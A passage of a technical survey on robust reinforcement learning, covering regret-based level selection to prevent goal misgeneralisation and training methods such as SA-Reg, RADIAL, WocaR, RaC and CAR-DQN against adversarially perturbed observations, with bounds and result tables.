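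The thresholds do not carry over from one task to another. When the observation encoded the dish only once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small α. The number of encodings barely changed how often the adversaries selected distinguishing levels. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that in the platform game CoinRun, making 2% of the training levels distinguishing was enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation without an adversary.

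Another experiment restricted the cheese in distinguishing training levels to a square region around the corner, then tested the policies with cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomisation failed for every region size. The adversaries raised the share of distinguishing levels and prevented misgeneralisation in some cases, so training with cheese near the corner can carry over to cheese far from it.

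### Blind spots

A high average over 256 random levels can hide individual failures. To look for them, Abdel Sadek and colleagues fixed one wall layout and one starting square and moved the cheese through 122 positions. For each training configuration, they tested the policy from the first of the eight seeds. More advanced methods and larger values of α generally produced policies that collected the cheese in more positions, but some policies that did well overall still failed to collect it in certain positions.

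One such position is enough to break a minimax guarantee, however well the policy does in the other 121.

### The reversal in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it used the max-latest estimator but did well with oracle-latest, so the estimator caused the poor result.

Distinguishing levels contain only three chests, and a policy is unlikely to open all of them quickly by chance. The highest return seen therefore stays low, and so does the estimated regret. Non-distinguishing levels contain ten chests, which makes a lucky episode more likely. The following figures are invented to illustrate the effect:

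| Level | Best return | Highest return seen | Current return | True regret | Max-latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The adversary plays the level with ten chests and misses 1.2 of the true regret. Robust replay and ACCEL make the same mistake, and ACCEL also fills the store with edited copies of the misjudged level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that this is why ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage. Domain randomisation doesn't estimate regret, so it keeps playing distinguishing levels at the rate α.

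A stronger adversary thus helps only if it maximises something close to true regret. A designer who cannot calculate the best possible return can still compare the adversary's levels with a random sample of levels. If one kind of level almost disappears from the store before the policy has done well in it, the estimator may be discarding levels that the policy needs.

### Levels the adversary cannot generate

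At α = 0, the underlying distribution contains no distinguishing levels, and robust replay has nothing to find. ACCEL can find them only if its edits can create them. In the main experiments they could not, because the edits never moved the cheese to or from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this version with three others, each applying twelve small edits to a level:

| Version of ACCEL | What the edits do in Cheese in the Corner |
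|---|---|
| Identity (main experiments) | Change walls and the starting square but leave the cheese where it is |
| Constant | Make eleven such changes, then put the cheese at a random position with probability α and in the corner otherwise |
| Binomial | Treat each of the twelve edits as a change of the first kind with probability 11/12, and otherwise reposition the cheese as in the constant version |
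| Unrestricted | Make eleven changes that leave the cheese alone, then put it at a random position |

The constant version did worse than the identity version, even though it can create distinguishing levels whenever α is positive and the identity version cannot. At α = 0.01, the constant version returns the cheese to the corner in 99 of every 100 copies of a distinguishing maze, so finding one such maze does not lead to many more. The identity version keeps the cheese in place in every copy. The binomial version keeps it in place in about 35% of its edited levels, and its performance was between those of the other two.

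The unrestricted version filled its store with distinguishing levels even at α = 0, with either estimator. The designer had to provide an edit that moved the cheese, but did not have to identify the proxy goal. In a less familiar task, the designer may not know which features the edits should vary, and a regret estimate cannot help find a level that the generator cannot produce.

### What common estimates measure

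Max-latest resembles MaxMC (*maximum Monte Carlo*), one of the two most common regret estimates. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, give the formulas. MaxMC takes the highest return seen in a level and subtracts the return V(o) that a *value network* predicts from the current observation o, averaged over the steps of an episode. *Positive value loss* has no record of past returns. It starts from the network's prediction error at each step,

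δ = reward + γ × V(next observation) − V(current observation),

where γ is the discount factor. At each step, it adds up the current and later errors, with less weight on later ones. It then sets negative sums to zero and averages over the episode. The score is high when the policy does better than the network predicted.

Both scores can misestimate regret at the two extremes of difficulty. If the mouse never finds the cheese and the network correctly predicts a return of 0, both scores are 0 even though regret may be close to 1. If the mouse always finds the cheese but the network predicts too low a return, both can be positive even though regret is 0. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* adds that positive value loss is biased because its target depends on the current policy, which may be far from optimal. MaxMC avoids this dependence in its target but still subtracts the network's prediction.

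Rutherford and colleagues tested both scores in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot navigates around obstacles using a laser range sensor. They took the best policy trained using prioritised replay with MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels, with its success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. True regret should fall as the success rate rises, but MaxMC correlated slightly with success. Positive value loss was weakly related to learnability, defined as p(1 − p) for a success rate of p, but it varied so much that many solved levels also scored highly. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value predictions caused these results, because the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

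They also measured the levels in each method's store during training, averaged over three seeds:

| Levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Prioritised replay, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Random levels | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Random levels selected for high learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

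The policies had already mastered most of the levels meant to challenge them. Their lower mean success rate on random levels does not prove that those levels were more useful, since some random levels are unsolvable and the median success rate across all of them was 0.99.

These results do not carry over directly to Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, because the mouse sees the whole maze and max-latest subtracts the policy's measured average return, so a poor value network cannot distort it. Max-latest shares only the other weakness, which is that it gives a low score to levels where the policy has never succeeded.

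*TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* propose new approximations of regret. *TRACED* also lists other scores that earlier work tried for choosing levels, including the randomness of the policy's actions and the one-step prediction error.

### Learnability as a target

Rutherford and colleagues' own method, *Sampling for Learnability*, chooses levels by the policy's success rate, p, instead of by estimated regret. It runs the current policy on several thousand random levels and keeps those with the highest p(1 − p). The policy then trains on these levels, sometimes mixed with new random ones, before the algorithm draws another sample. The reasoning is that p measures how often the policy has a success to learn from, and 1 − p measures how much it could still improve.

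In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar success rates over the full range of random solvable levels, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the levels where each method did worst. Only an oracle matched it on both these levels and a set of hand-designed ones. The oracle scored levels by failure rate, 1 − p, and sampled only solvable ones, so its score was close to true regret. This supports regret as an objective and suggests that inaccurate estimates caused the regret-based methods' poor performance. The oracle did badly when it could also sample unsolvable levels, because 1 − p is highest on them.

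Replacing MaxMC with learnability inside prioritised replay and ACCEL improved both methods, which is further evidence that the score was the main problem. Treating levels the same way whenever their success rate was strictly between 0 and 1 worked less well than using p(1 − p), but better than the regret-based methods. Much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out levels that the policy always or never solves.

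The additional sampling took little time because the simulator ran thousands of levels in parallel. A run in JaxNav took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomisation and 84 for robust replay. In a slow simulator, the sampling could add much more time. The formula requires deterministic levels with only two outcomes, success and failure.

Learnability is not a substitute for regret when the aim is a worst-case guarantee. A mouse that reaches the cheese in 1% of attempts has a regret of about 0.99 in that level but a learnability of only 0.0099. The expected max-latest estimate after two episodes is also 0.0099, so neither score identifies the levels where a policy almost always pursues a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody has studied learnability as a defence against goal misgeneralisation. Learnability might help if the policy sometimes reaches the true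 goal by chance, but it is 0 for a policy that never reaches that goal.

### Convergence does not correct the estimate

Monette and colleagues address the instability of PAIRED with an algorithm that provably passes through a nearly stationary policy during training. Their theorem covers regret because the best return in a level does not depend on the policy, so any return the policy gains is an equal loss for the adversary. However, the regret version of the algorithm in their proof uses the best return in every level, which other methods have to estimate.

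By the same argument, the theorem would also apply if each best return were replaced by a fixed number that was too low. Training would then approach a stationary point of the wrong objective. In Keys and Chests, it could reliably converge to a policy that does well only where the estimator detects regret. The guarantee also requires many training steps, since the bound on their number contains a term that grows sixteenfold when the gradient tolerance is halved.

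The theorem does not cover learnability, because the adversary's gain is no longer the policy's loss. Monette and colleagues still used it in practice. Their extended version of learnability multiplies the standard deviation of the return by a factor that is largest for levels of average difficulty. In several environments, levels where the policy did very badly could score highly without this factor, because their returns varied widely.

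Their results, averaged over ten seeds, differed between environments. True regret did best in their maze benchmark. In XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals also vary and the best return is unknown, their algorithm clearly improved on earlier methods only when it used learnability. In Craftax, a more complex survival game, their algorithm with learnability also beat prioritised replay with MaxMC, but it did about as well as Sampling for Learnability, a simpler method that uses the same score.

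## Replacing the worst observation error with a bound, a penalty or a value estimate

An adversary that corrupts observations acts at every step, whereas one that chooses levels acts once per episode. The best attack on observations changes whenever the policy does, so computing it exactly would mean solving a second reinforcement learning problem after each update. Several methods therefore optimise a surrogate that needs no attacker: a bound on how much a corrupted observation can change the policy's output, a loss based on the least favourable action probabilities, or an estimate of the return under attack.

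### The state-adversarial process

The usual model is the *state-adversarial Markov decision process* from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. As before, the policy acts on a reading x from the allowed set B(s), while the environment continues from the true state s. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value of a state satisfies

V_w(s) = min over x in B(s) of Σ π(a | x) × E[reward + γ V_w(next state)],

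where the sum runs over actions a. This is an ordinary decision problem with the readings as the adversary's actions, so an optimal attack always exists and never needs to randomise.

The outer problem is harder. Iyengar's recursion works backward one state at a time because the policy's choice of action in one state doesn't affect its choice in any other. Here, the policy's behaviour at reading x applies in every state that the adversary can make look like x, and the best action in one of those states may be the worst in another.

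The appendix of the same work illustrates this with three states, described here as rooms in a circle. In room 1, moving to the next room earns 1. In rooms 2 and 3, staying earns 1. All other actions earn 0. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can make any room look like any other. The published list of transitions contains minor errors, so this description follows the values reported with it. The last row is an additional calculation.

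| Policy | Worst-case value in room 1 | In room 2 | In room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves on in room 1, stays in rooms 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin everywhere | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always moves on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Always stays | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stays with probability 0.9 everywhere | 61 | 66 | 63 |

The first policy is optimal without an adversary and earns 100 from every room. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary shows it room 2 when it is in room 1 and room 1 when it is anywhere else. No policy is best in all three rooms under attack. To get 100 in room 2, a policy must always stay, whatever the reading, but it then gets 0 in room 1, where a coin toss gets 50.

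The theorem therefore rules out a policy that is best from every state. If the designer fixes the starting distribution, and there are finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy still has the highest worst-case return. But that policy depends on the starting distribution, and the usual recursion cannot find it.

An adversary that tampers with actions instead of observations causes no such conflict. Suppose it can replace an intended action a′ with any action b from a set N(a′). If Q(s, a) is the value of carrying out action a in state s, the optimal values satisfy

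Q(s, a) = E[reward + γ max over a′ of min over b in N(a′) of Q(next state, b)].

Applying the right-hand side to two guesses for Q shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated application converges to a single solution. The policy still sees the true state, so it can pick the best intended action in each state separately.

### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

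*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conflict between states is rare in practice. The paper restricts the adversary to readings that have the same optimal actions as the true state. Under this restriction, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy. A preliminary version from 2024 stated the restriction as a consistency assumption.

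A policy that is optimal without an adversary still picks an action that is optimal in the true state, whatever observation the adversary shows it. The attack therefore does not lower its return, and no policy can get a higher return under attack than the best policy gets without one.

Under this restriction, the adversary can still confuse rooms 2 and 3, but it can no longer disguise room 1, the disguise that made the three rooms difficult. The score of the first policy in the table therefore rises from 0 to 100 in every room. How much the theorem loses by assuming the restriction depends on how often a permitted reading calls for a different action.

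Li and colleagues prove that this happens only near a tie between actions or near a jump in the optimal values. They estimate the volume of such states as roughly proportional to ρ^d, where ρ is the radius of permitted errors and d is the number of dimensions of the state. That estimate fits isolated points, but if optimal values are continuous and different actions are best in different regions, ties form the boundaries between those regions. The states within ρ of a boundary have a volume proportional to ρ, which is much larger. An adversary can also wait for the policy to cross a boundary, so it may have many opportunities to attack even if the volume is small.

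Near a tie between actions, though, choosing the wrong one lowers the return only slightly. Suppose the optimal value of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. If an action is optimal for a reading within ρ of the true state, its value in the true state is at most 2Lρ below that of the best action, and the total loss over an episode is at most 2Lρ/(1 − γ). With L = 1, ρ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.2 on a scale where the best return is 1. The greater danger is where action values jump between nearby states. A car whose position reading is slightly off may turn into a wall, and a mouse that misjudges its position by one square may turn before it reaches the opening.

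Li and colleagues support the assumption with results from four Atari games, in which returns with and without attacks stayed almost equal throughout training. Those attacks changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. At 5/255, the same method's return in RoadRunner dropped from 49,398 to 15,592. This drop does not prove that the larger errors changed the optimal action, because the policies had trained only at 1/255. However, the nearly equal returns at 1/255 do not establish the assumption for larger errors either.

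### Penalising changes in the policy's output

If false readings hardly change the policy's action probabilities, an attack cannot do much damage. The 2020 work expresses this as a bound in which the loss of return under the optimal attack is at most a constant times the largest *total variation distance* between the policy's action probabilities at a state and at any of that state's permitted readings. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and it lies between 0 and 1.

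The training penalty based on this bound is known as SA-Reg. For a policy that draws continuous actions from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and fixed standard deviations σ_i, it is

½ Σ over visited states s of max over x in B(s) of Σ_i (μ_i(x) − μ_i(s))² / σ_i².

The designer adds this to the ordinary loss with a weight w. Unlike the bound, the penalty replaces total variation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, which limits total variation from above, and it sums over the visited states instead of taking the worst one. For a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value, the penalty instead applies when a permitted reading makes another action's estimated value close to or higher than the preferred action's.

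The inner maximum is still hard to compute. The penalty and its gradient are both zero at x = s, so a gradient search that starts from the true state never moves. One solution adds random noise to the search, which may still miss the worst reading and underestimate how much the network's output changes. Another, *convex relaxation*, calculates a range that is guaranteed to contain the output for every permitted reading, but it may overestimate the change.

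The simplest form of relaxation shows why. Suppose a reading lies between −0.1 and 0.1, two hidden units both compute 1 plus the reading, and the output subtracts one unit from the other, so it is always 0. A method that tracks each unit separately gives a range of 0.9 to 1.1 for both, and therefore −0.2 to 0.2 for the output. Training on such a range also discourages behaviour that no false reading can produce.

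The first experiments used PPO on simulated robots. Each cell gives the reward without an attack and then under the strongest of five attacks:

| Task | PPO without the penalty | Penalty, with noisy search | Penalty, with relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

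The penalty improved performance under attack in every task, and in Humanoid it also improved performance without an attack. The noisy search did better than the relaxation against these attacks, although only the relaxation provides a guarantee. Training directly on attacked observations mostly failed, and in Hopper it earned a reward of at most 174 even without an attack.

### Using the worst action probabilities

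SA-Reg for continuous actions penalises a change in behaviour whether or not it matters. If two routes to the cheese are equally good, a false reading that makes the mouse switch between them does no harm, but the penalty is the same as for a switch to a bad route. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, take the value of the actions into account. Their method, RADIAL, minimises

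m × ordinary loss + (1 − m) × adversarial loss,

where m lies between 0 and 1.

For PPO, the adversarial loss uses the *advantage* A(s, a), which is the expected return after action a minus the policy's average return from that state. Ordinary PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. RADIAL does the same with the least favourable probabilities over all permitted readings:

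worst-case probability of a = the lower bound on π(a | x) if A(s, a) ≥ 0, or the upper bound if A(s, a) < 0.

The loss is then

−E[min(q × A, clip(q) × A)],

where q is the worst-case probability divided by the probability under the previous policy, and clip keeps q close to 1. For instance, suppose an action has probability 0.6 at the true state and between 0.4 and 0.75 across the permitted readings. If it is a good action, training works on the 0.4, and if it is a bad one, on the 0.75. The worst-case probabilities of different actions can come from different readings, so the loss may correspond to an attack stronger than any single reading allows.

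For policies that compare estimated action values, RADIAL penalises overlap between the ranges of those values. If a is the chosen action and y an alternative, the penalty is

gap × max(0, highest value of y − lowest value of a + ½ gap),

where the gap is Q(s, a) − Q(s, y), or 0 if y has the higher value. Suppose a is worth 1.0, one alternative 0.95 and another 0.2, and false readings can move each estimate by 0.3. The ranges of a and the good alternative overlap heavily, but the gap is only 0.05, so the penalty is about 0.03. The bad alternative has no actual overlap with a. Its penalty is still 0.16, because the formula requires a margin of half the gap and a mistake would be costly.

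Oikarinen and colleagues report that RADIAL needed between half and a tenth of the computation of SA-Reg and withstood perturbations up to five times stronger than earlier methods could. In ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, its policies also kept high rewards under attack in levels they had not trained on. In Li and colleagues' Atari runs, RADIAL took about 12 hours and SA-Reg about 27.

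### Estimating the value under attack

Neither loss directly accounts for what happens after a mistake. Suppose the mouse can take a short ledge worth 0.95 or a longer corridor worth 0.90. If it misjudges its position on the ledge, it falls and gets 0, whereas in the corridor it bumps into a wall and still gets 0.88. A robust mouse should take the corridor, but a penalty on changes in output only trains it to act consistently on whichever route it takes.

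*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) introduced a method, WocaR-RL, that learns the value of each action under attack. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, restate its central equation as

Q_w(s, a) = E[reward + γ min over a′ in M(s′) of Q_w(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and M(s′) contains every action that some permitted reading of s′ would trigger. Relaxation gives an approximation of M(s′), so the method can learn Q_w from ordinary episodes, without training an attacker. PPO then uses Q_w in place of the advantage, which favours actions leading to places where mistakes are cheap. In the example, Q_w is about 0 for the ledge and 0.88 for the corridor.

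Li and colleagues use a related equation with a different aim. They look for the values of an optimal robust policy, so the policy's choice at the false reading depends on the same function Q that measures the damage in the true state:

Q(s, a) = E[reward + γ min over x in B(s′) of Q(s′, best action at x according to Q)].

Unlike the equation for tampered actions, this equation does not always bring different guesses closer together when applied repeatedly. A small change in Q can change the best action at x, which can greatly change the value in the true state. Under the restriction on readings, the ordinary optimal values still solve the equation.

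### One family of bounds

The three methods have different motivations, but Andam and colleagues connect each to a bound on the same quantity. Let J(π) be the return without an attack and π_w the behaviour that results when the optimal adversary supplies the readings. The *gap* is J(π) − J(π_w). Let D be the total variation distance between π and π_w, averaged over the states that the unattacked policy visits. They prove

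gap ≤ K D (SA-Reg),

gap ≤ −E[A(s, a_w)] / (1 − γ) + K′ D (RADIAL),

gap ≤ −E[A_w(s, a)] / (1 − γ) + 2K D (WocaR).

Here a_w is an action drawn under attack, a is an action drawn without one, and A_w is the advantage calculated from values under attack. The constants are K = 2R/(1 − γ)² and K′ = 2γA_max/(1 − γ)², where R and A_max are the largest absolute reward and advantage.

The first term of the RADIAL bound measures the immediate harm from wrong actions in states that the unattacked policy visits. The second term accounts for an attacked policy drifting into other states, where wrong actions may do more harm. This is a good reason to combine RADIAL with SA-Reg.

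The WocaR bound gives a weaker one. A standard identity, which Andam and colleagues list as a lemma, implies that E[A_w(s, a)] / (1 − γ) equals the gap itself. The bound therefore says that the gap is at most 2KD minus the gap, which is the SA-Reg bound rearranged. A different theorem of theirs explains the combination better. When training moves from policy π_k to π, the return under attack rises by at least

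E[A_w(s, a)] / (1 − γ) − K″ D − γK″ D_k,

where A_w now belongs to π_k, the states are those π_k visits, D_k is the average distance between the two policies, and K″ has the same form as K with the largest worst-case advantage in place of R. Choosing actions with good values under attack thus helps only if the attacked policy still carries out those actions, which is what SA-Reg encourages.

Andam and colleagues also correct the constant in the original SA-Reg bound. The 2020 version, 2R[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²], omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from its first term. With a discount factor of 0.99 and R = 1, the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000, so the error made little difference in practice.

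### How loose the bound is at a discount of 0.99

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no return can exceed 100. The SA-Reg bound is 20,000 × D, which reaches 100 at D = 0.005. The bound is therefore uninformative if an attack shifts the action probabilities by more than half a percentage point on average.

Two simple environments show where the looseness comes from. In both, the policy always acts correctly without an attack and earns 1 at every step, and the attack makes it choose a wrong action with probability D. In the forgiving environment, a mistake costs only the reward for that step, so the gap is 100D. In the unforgiving one, the first mistake ends all reward. These figures follow from the definitions:

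| Average shift D | SA-Reg bound | Gap in the forgiving environment | Gap in the unforgiving environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 0.5 | 33.4 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 1 | 50.3 |

At D = 0.001, the bound is about twice the true gap when mistakes are permanent and 200 times the gap when they are not. The RADIAL bound is little better when mistakes are not permanent, because its first term already equals the true gap of 0.1 and its second adds 19.8. A designer can use such bounds to decide what to penalise, but not to certify how much return a trained policy would lose.

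### From a fixed weight to a learned multiplier

The weight w on a penalty determines how much ordinary return the policy gives up for robustness. Designers usually try several values and keep the best one fixed throughout training. Andam and colleagues instead maximise return subject to a limit on the gap, set as a fraction of the current return. They replace the gap with its upper bound C and update the weight after each batch:

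w ← max(0, w + step size × (C − permitted gap)).

The weight w rises while the bound exceeds the limit and falls once the bound is below it. This makes w a Lagrange multiplier, and the earlier methods correspond to keeping it fixed. The versions based on SA-Reg and RADIAL are called RaC-SA and RaC-Radial. A third version, RaC-Mono, instead requires that return under attack never fall from one update to the next.

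The implementation does not enforce the limit exactly. It takes the largest reward and advantage from the current batch, rescales the gradients, and omits the terms for the distance between successive policies. Andam and colleagues calculate how far omitting these terms could let the gap exceed its limit. For RaC-SA at a discount factor of 0.99, the excess is up to 40,000 times the average change in action probabilities. An update that changes them by 0.01 on average could therefore, in theory, let the gap exceed its limit by 400, which is four times the highest possible return.

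They trained all methods for 2 million steps and tested each reported policy against 2,328 learned attackers from three families. The cells give the return without an attack and then the lowest return across the three families:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
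| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR with SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding SA-Reg raised the attacked return of both RADIAL and WocaR in all three tasks. The collapse of WocaR without SA-Reg is weak evidence about the published method, which, as Li and colleagues note, already includes a KL penalty. One of the constrained methods had the best result under attack in each task, but it was not always the same one, and RaC-SA did slightly worse than plain SA-Reg in Hopper.

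Policies did not reliably stay within the limits used in training. In Walker2d, the reported RaC-SA policy was trained with a limit of 10% but lost 33% of its return under attack. In Hopper, RaC-Radial was trained with a limit of 20% and lost 43%. These comparisons are only approximate, because the limit applies to discounted return during training. A stricter limit did not always improve return under attack, so in practice the limit has to be tuned. Under one family of attacks in HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial's return was 888 with a limit of 10%, 4,680 with 20% and 3,769 with 50%.

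Andam and colleagues also selected each reported policy partly by its performance under attack, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic. The standard deviations are large, at least 1,333 for RaC-Radial under each family of attacks in Walker2d.

### Why a small average error is not enough

If the ordinary optimal policy is already robust under the restriction on readings, ordinary training should produce robust policies, but it does not. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. Value-based methods minimise the *Bellman error*, the difference between the estimate Q(s, a) and the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. An exact solution has no Bellman error anywhere, but an approximate solution usually has a small average error and can still have large errors in a few places.

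Suppose the state is a position between 0 and 1, and false readings can be off by 0.01. The good action is worth 1 and the bad action 0.5 everywhere. The learned values are exact except in 50 evenly spaced spikes, each 0.00001 wide, where the bad action appears to be worth 1.1. This example is not from Li and colleagues, but it follows the argument of their theorem:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
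| Average error for the bad action | 0.0003 |
| Root-mean-square error for the bad action | 0.013 |
| Largest error | 0.6 |
| Share of positions where the policy errs without an attack | 0.05% |
| Share of positions where an attack can make it err | 100% |

The spikes are 0.02 apart, so a false reading can always land on one. Without an attack, the policy almost never encounters a spike, so the spikes barely affect an average over visited states.

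If the largest error is below 0.25, the good action's estimated value is always above 0.75 and the bad action's is always below it, so no false reading can reverse their order. The largest error over all states and actions is called the *infinity norm* of the error. Li and colleagues prove that, in at least one environment, the average of any fixed power of the error can be small while almost all states are vulnerable, whereas a small infinity norm confines the vulnerable states to a narrow region around the point where the optimal action changes. The theorem shows that fragile solutions exist, but it does not show that training necessarily finds them.

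The true values are unknown during training, so the designer has to control the largest Bellman error instead of the value error. If the largest Bellman error is at most e, the value estimates are off by at most e/(1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.99, guaranteeing value errors below 0.25 therefore requires Bellman errors below 0.0025 in every state, including those the policy has never visited.

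Li and colleagues' method, CAR-DQN, uses a surrogate. For each transition in a batch, it compares the target value from the true state with the estimate at the worst permitted reading:

error_i = max over x in B(s_i) of |reward_i + γ × best value in the next state − Q(x, a_i)|.

The target is computed from the true state because the simulator cannot simulate what would follow from the false one. In a smooth environment, the resulting inaccuracy is at most proportional to ρ. Training only on the largest error in a batch would waste most of the data, so the loss weights each error in proportion to exp(error_i / k). With errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, the largest gets 45% of the weight at k = 1 and nearly all of it at k = 0.1. Its weight approaches 25%, an equal share, as k tends to infinity.

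On four Atari games with pixel changes of up to 1/255, returns under a gradient-based attack were as follows:

| Game | Ordinary average Bellman error | CAR-DQN, equal weights | CAR-DQN, k = 1 | CAR-DQN, largest error only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21 | 20.7 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 0 | 30.9 | 33.2 | 31.5 |
| BankHeist | 27 | 1,316 | 1,357 | 1,289 |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 36,760 | 48,230 | 24,540 |

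Most of the improvement over the ordinary error seems to come from searching around each state for the worst reading, and less from emphasising the worst state in the batch. CAR-DQN with equal weights averages over the batch, as the ordinary error does, but it was almost as robust as with unequal weights in three games and scored far above 0 in RoadRunner. This weakens Li and colleagues' claim that the failure of the ordinary error confirms the need for the infinity norm. The search can be enough even with averaging, as in the example of the spikes. Every position there has a spike within 0.01, so the largest error near each position is 0.6, and the average of these largest errors is also 0.6.

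CAR-PPO, a version for PPO, had the best worst-case scores on four simulated robots, each tested with six attacks. In Walker2d it scored 4,303, compared with 1,064 for the best earlier method in the comparison. That result depended on k. The score fell to 1,098 when k was ten times smaller and to 1,362 when k was ten times larger. RADIAL also remained better in RoadRunner when attacks were stronger than in training, scoring 42,162 against 28,588 at an attack strength of 3/255.

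### The cost when attacks are weak or absent

Worst-case training may lower return under ordinary conditions. Li and colleagues argue that it need not, because under their assumption the same policy is optimal with and without an attack. CAR-DQN scored 49,398 in RoadRunner without an attack, compared with 41,492 for the ordinary network. But CAR-DQN started from that network and trained for another 4.5 million steps, so the extra training may explain part of the improvement.

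The theorem also concerns exact optima. Andam and colleagues' results show the conflict among near-optimal policies. In Hopper, all three constrained methods did worse without an attack than the methods they extend, and RaC-SA lost more than a third of SA-Reg's return. In Walker2d, WocaR by itself scored 6,403 without an attack and 185 in the worst case, while RaC-Radial scored 5,585 and 4,644. WocaR therefore has the higher average return of the two if the worst attack occurs in fewer than about 15% of episodes.

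Li and colleagues also mention a defence from a separate 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues, which adapts at test time using a family of *non-dominated* policies. A policy is non-dominated if no other policy does at least as well against every attacker and better against at least one. Applied to the eight Walker2d policies, with no attack as one condition and the three attack families as the others, this test removes four, because RaC-Radial beats them in every condition. The four that remain offer different compromises:

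| Policy | Return without an attack | Lowest return under attack |
|---|---|---|
| WocaR | 6,403 | 185 |
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 401 |
| RaC-SA | 5,763 | 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,644 |

Selecting by maximin return keeps only RaC-Radial. An adaptive defence can keep all four policies, use WocaR while returns are high, and switch to another when they drop. Its benefit depends on how quickly it detects an attack. WocaR's return is 817 higher than RaC-Radial's in each unattacked episode and 4,459 lower in each episode under the worst attack, so one such attacked episode before the switch cancels the gain from more than five unattacked ones.

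## How fully to solve the adversary's problem at each policy update

Bounds and penalties do not need an attacker. Training against an actual attacker can cover attacks that do their damage over many steps, but the attacker must be updated as the policy changes. The designer therefore has to decide how much to optimize the attacker before each policy update. More optimization makes the attacker more accurate but does not always produce a better policy.

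### A complete best response before every step

The most expensive arrangement is the first algorithm of Liu and colleagues, whose adversary is an opponent in the same environment. Each update has two steps:

1. Find the attacker's best response to the current policy.
2. Take one small gradient step that raises the policy's return against that attacker, treating the attacker as fixed.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the two sides should move by such different amounts. Suppose the policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. The adversary's best response is to play paper every round, and the policy then loses 0.3 per round on average. Shifting five percentage points from rock to scissors reduces the worst-case loss to 0.2, and two more such shifts reduce it to 0.05. If both sides jump to their best responses, the policy cycles from rock to scissors to paper and back to rock,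 and loses every round to the adversary's next response. Liu and colleagues tried simultaneous and alternating updates, with both sides taking either small steps or full best responses. All four combinations failed to reach low exploitability, whereas a best-responding attacker and a slowly changing policy brought it close to 0.

They also prove that this arrangement finds the most robust policy. Averaged over T updates, the policy's worst-case return is within ε of the best possible, where T is proportional to 1/ε². The constant of proportionality depends on the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor and a *mismatch coefficient*, which measures how much more often certain policies visit a state than episodes start there. The theorem covers policies stored as a table of action probabilities for each state and updated with exact gradients, but not neural networks.

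The stated rate seems too optimistic. The last step of the proof bounds the policy's shortfall by a multiple of a gradient's squared norm. But if the return rises linearly with a small slope, the shortfall is proportional to the slope, which is much larger than the slope's square. Using the norm itself makes T proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerance ε multiplies the bound by 16 instead of 4. The policy still approaches the global optimum.

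### An adversary that learns faster

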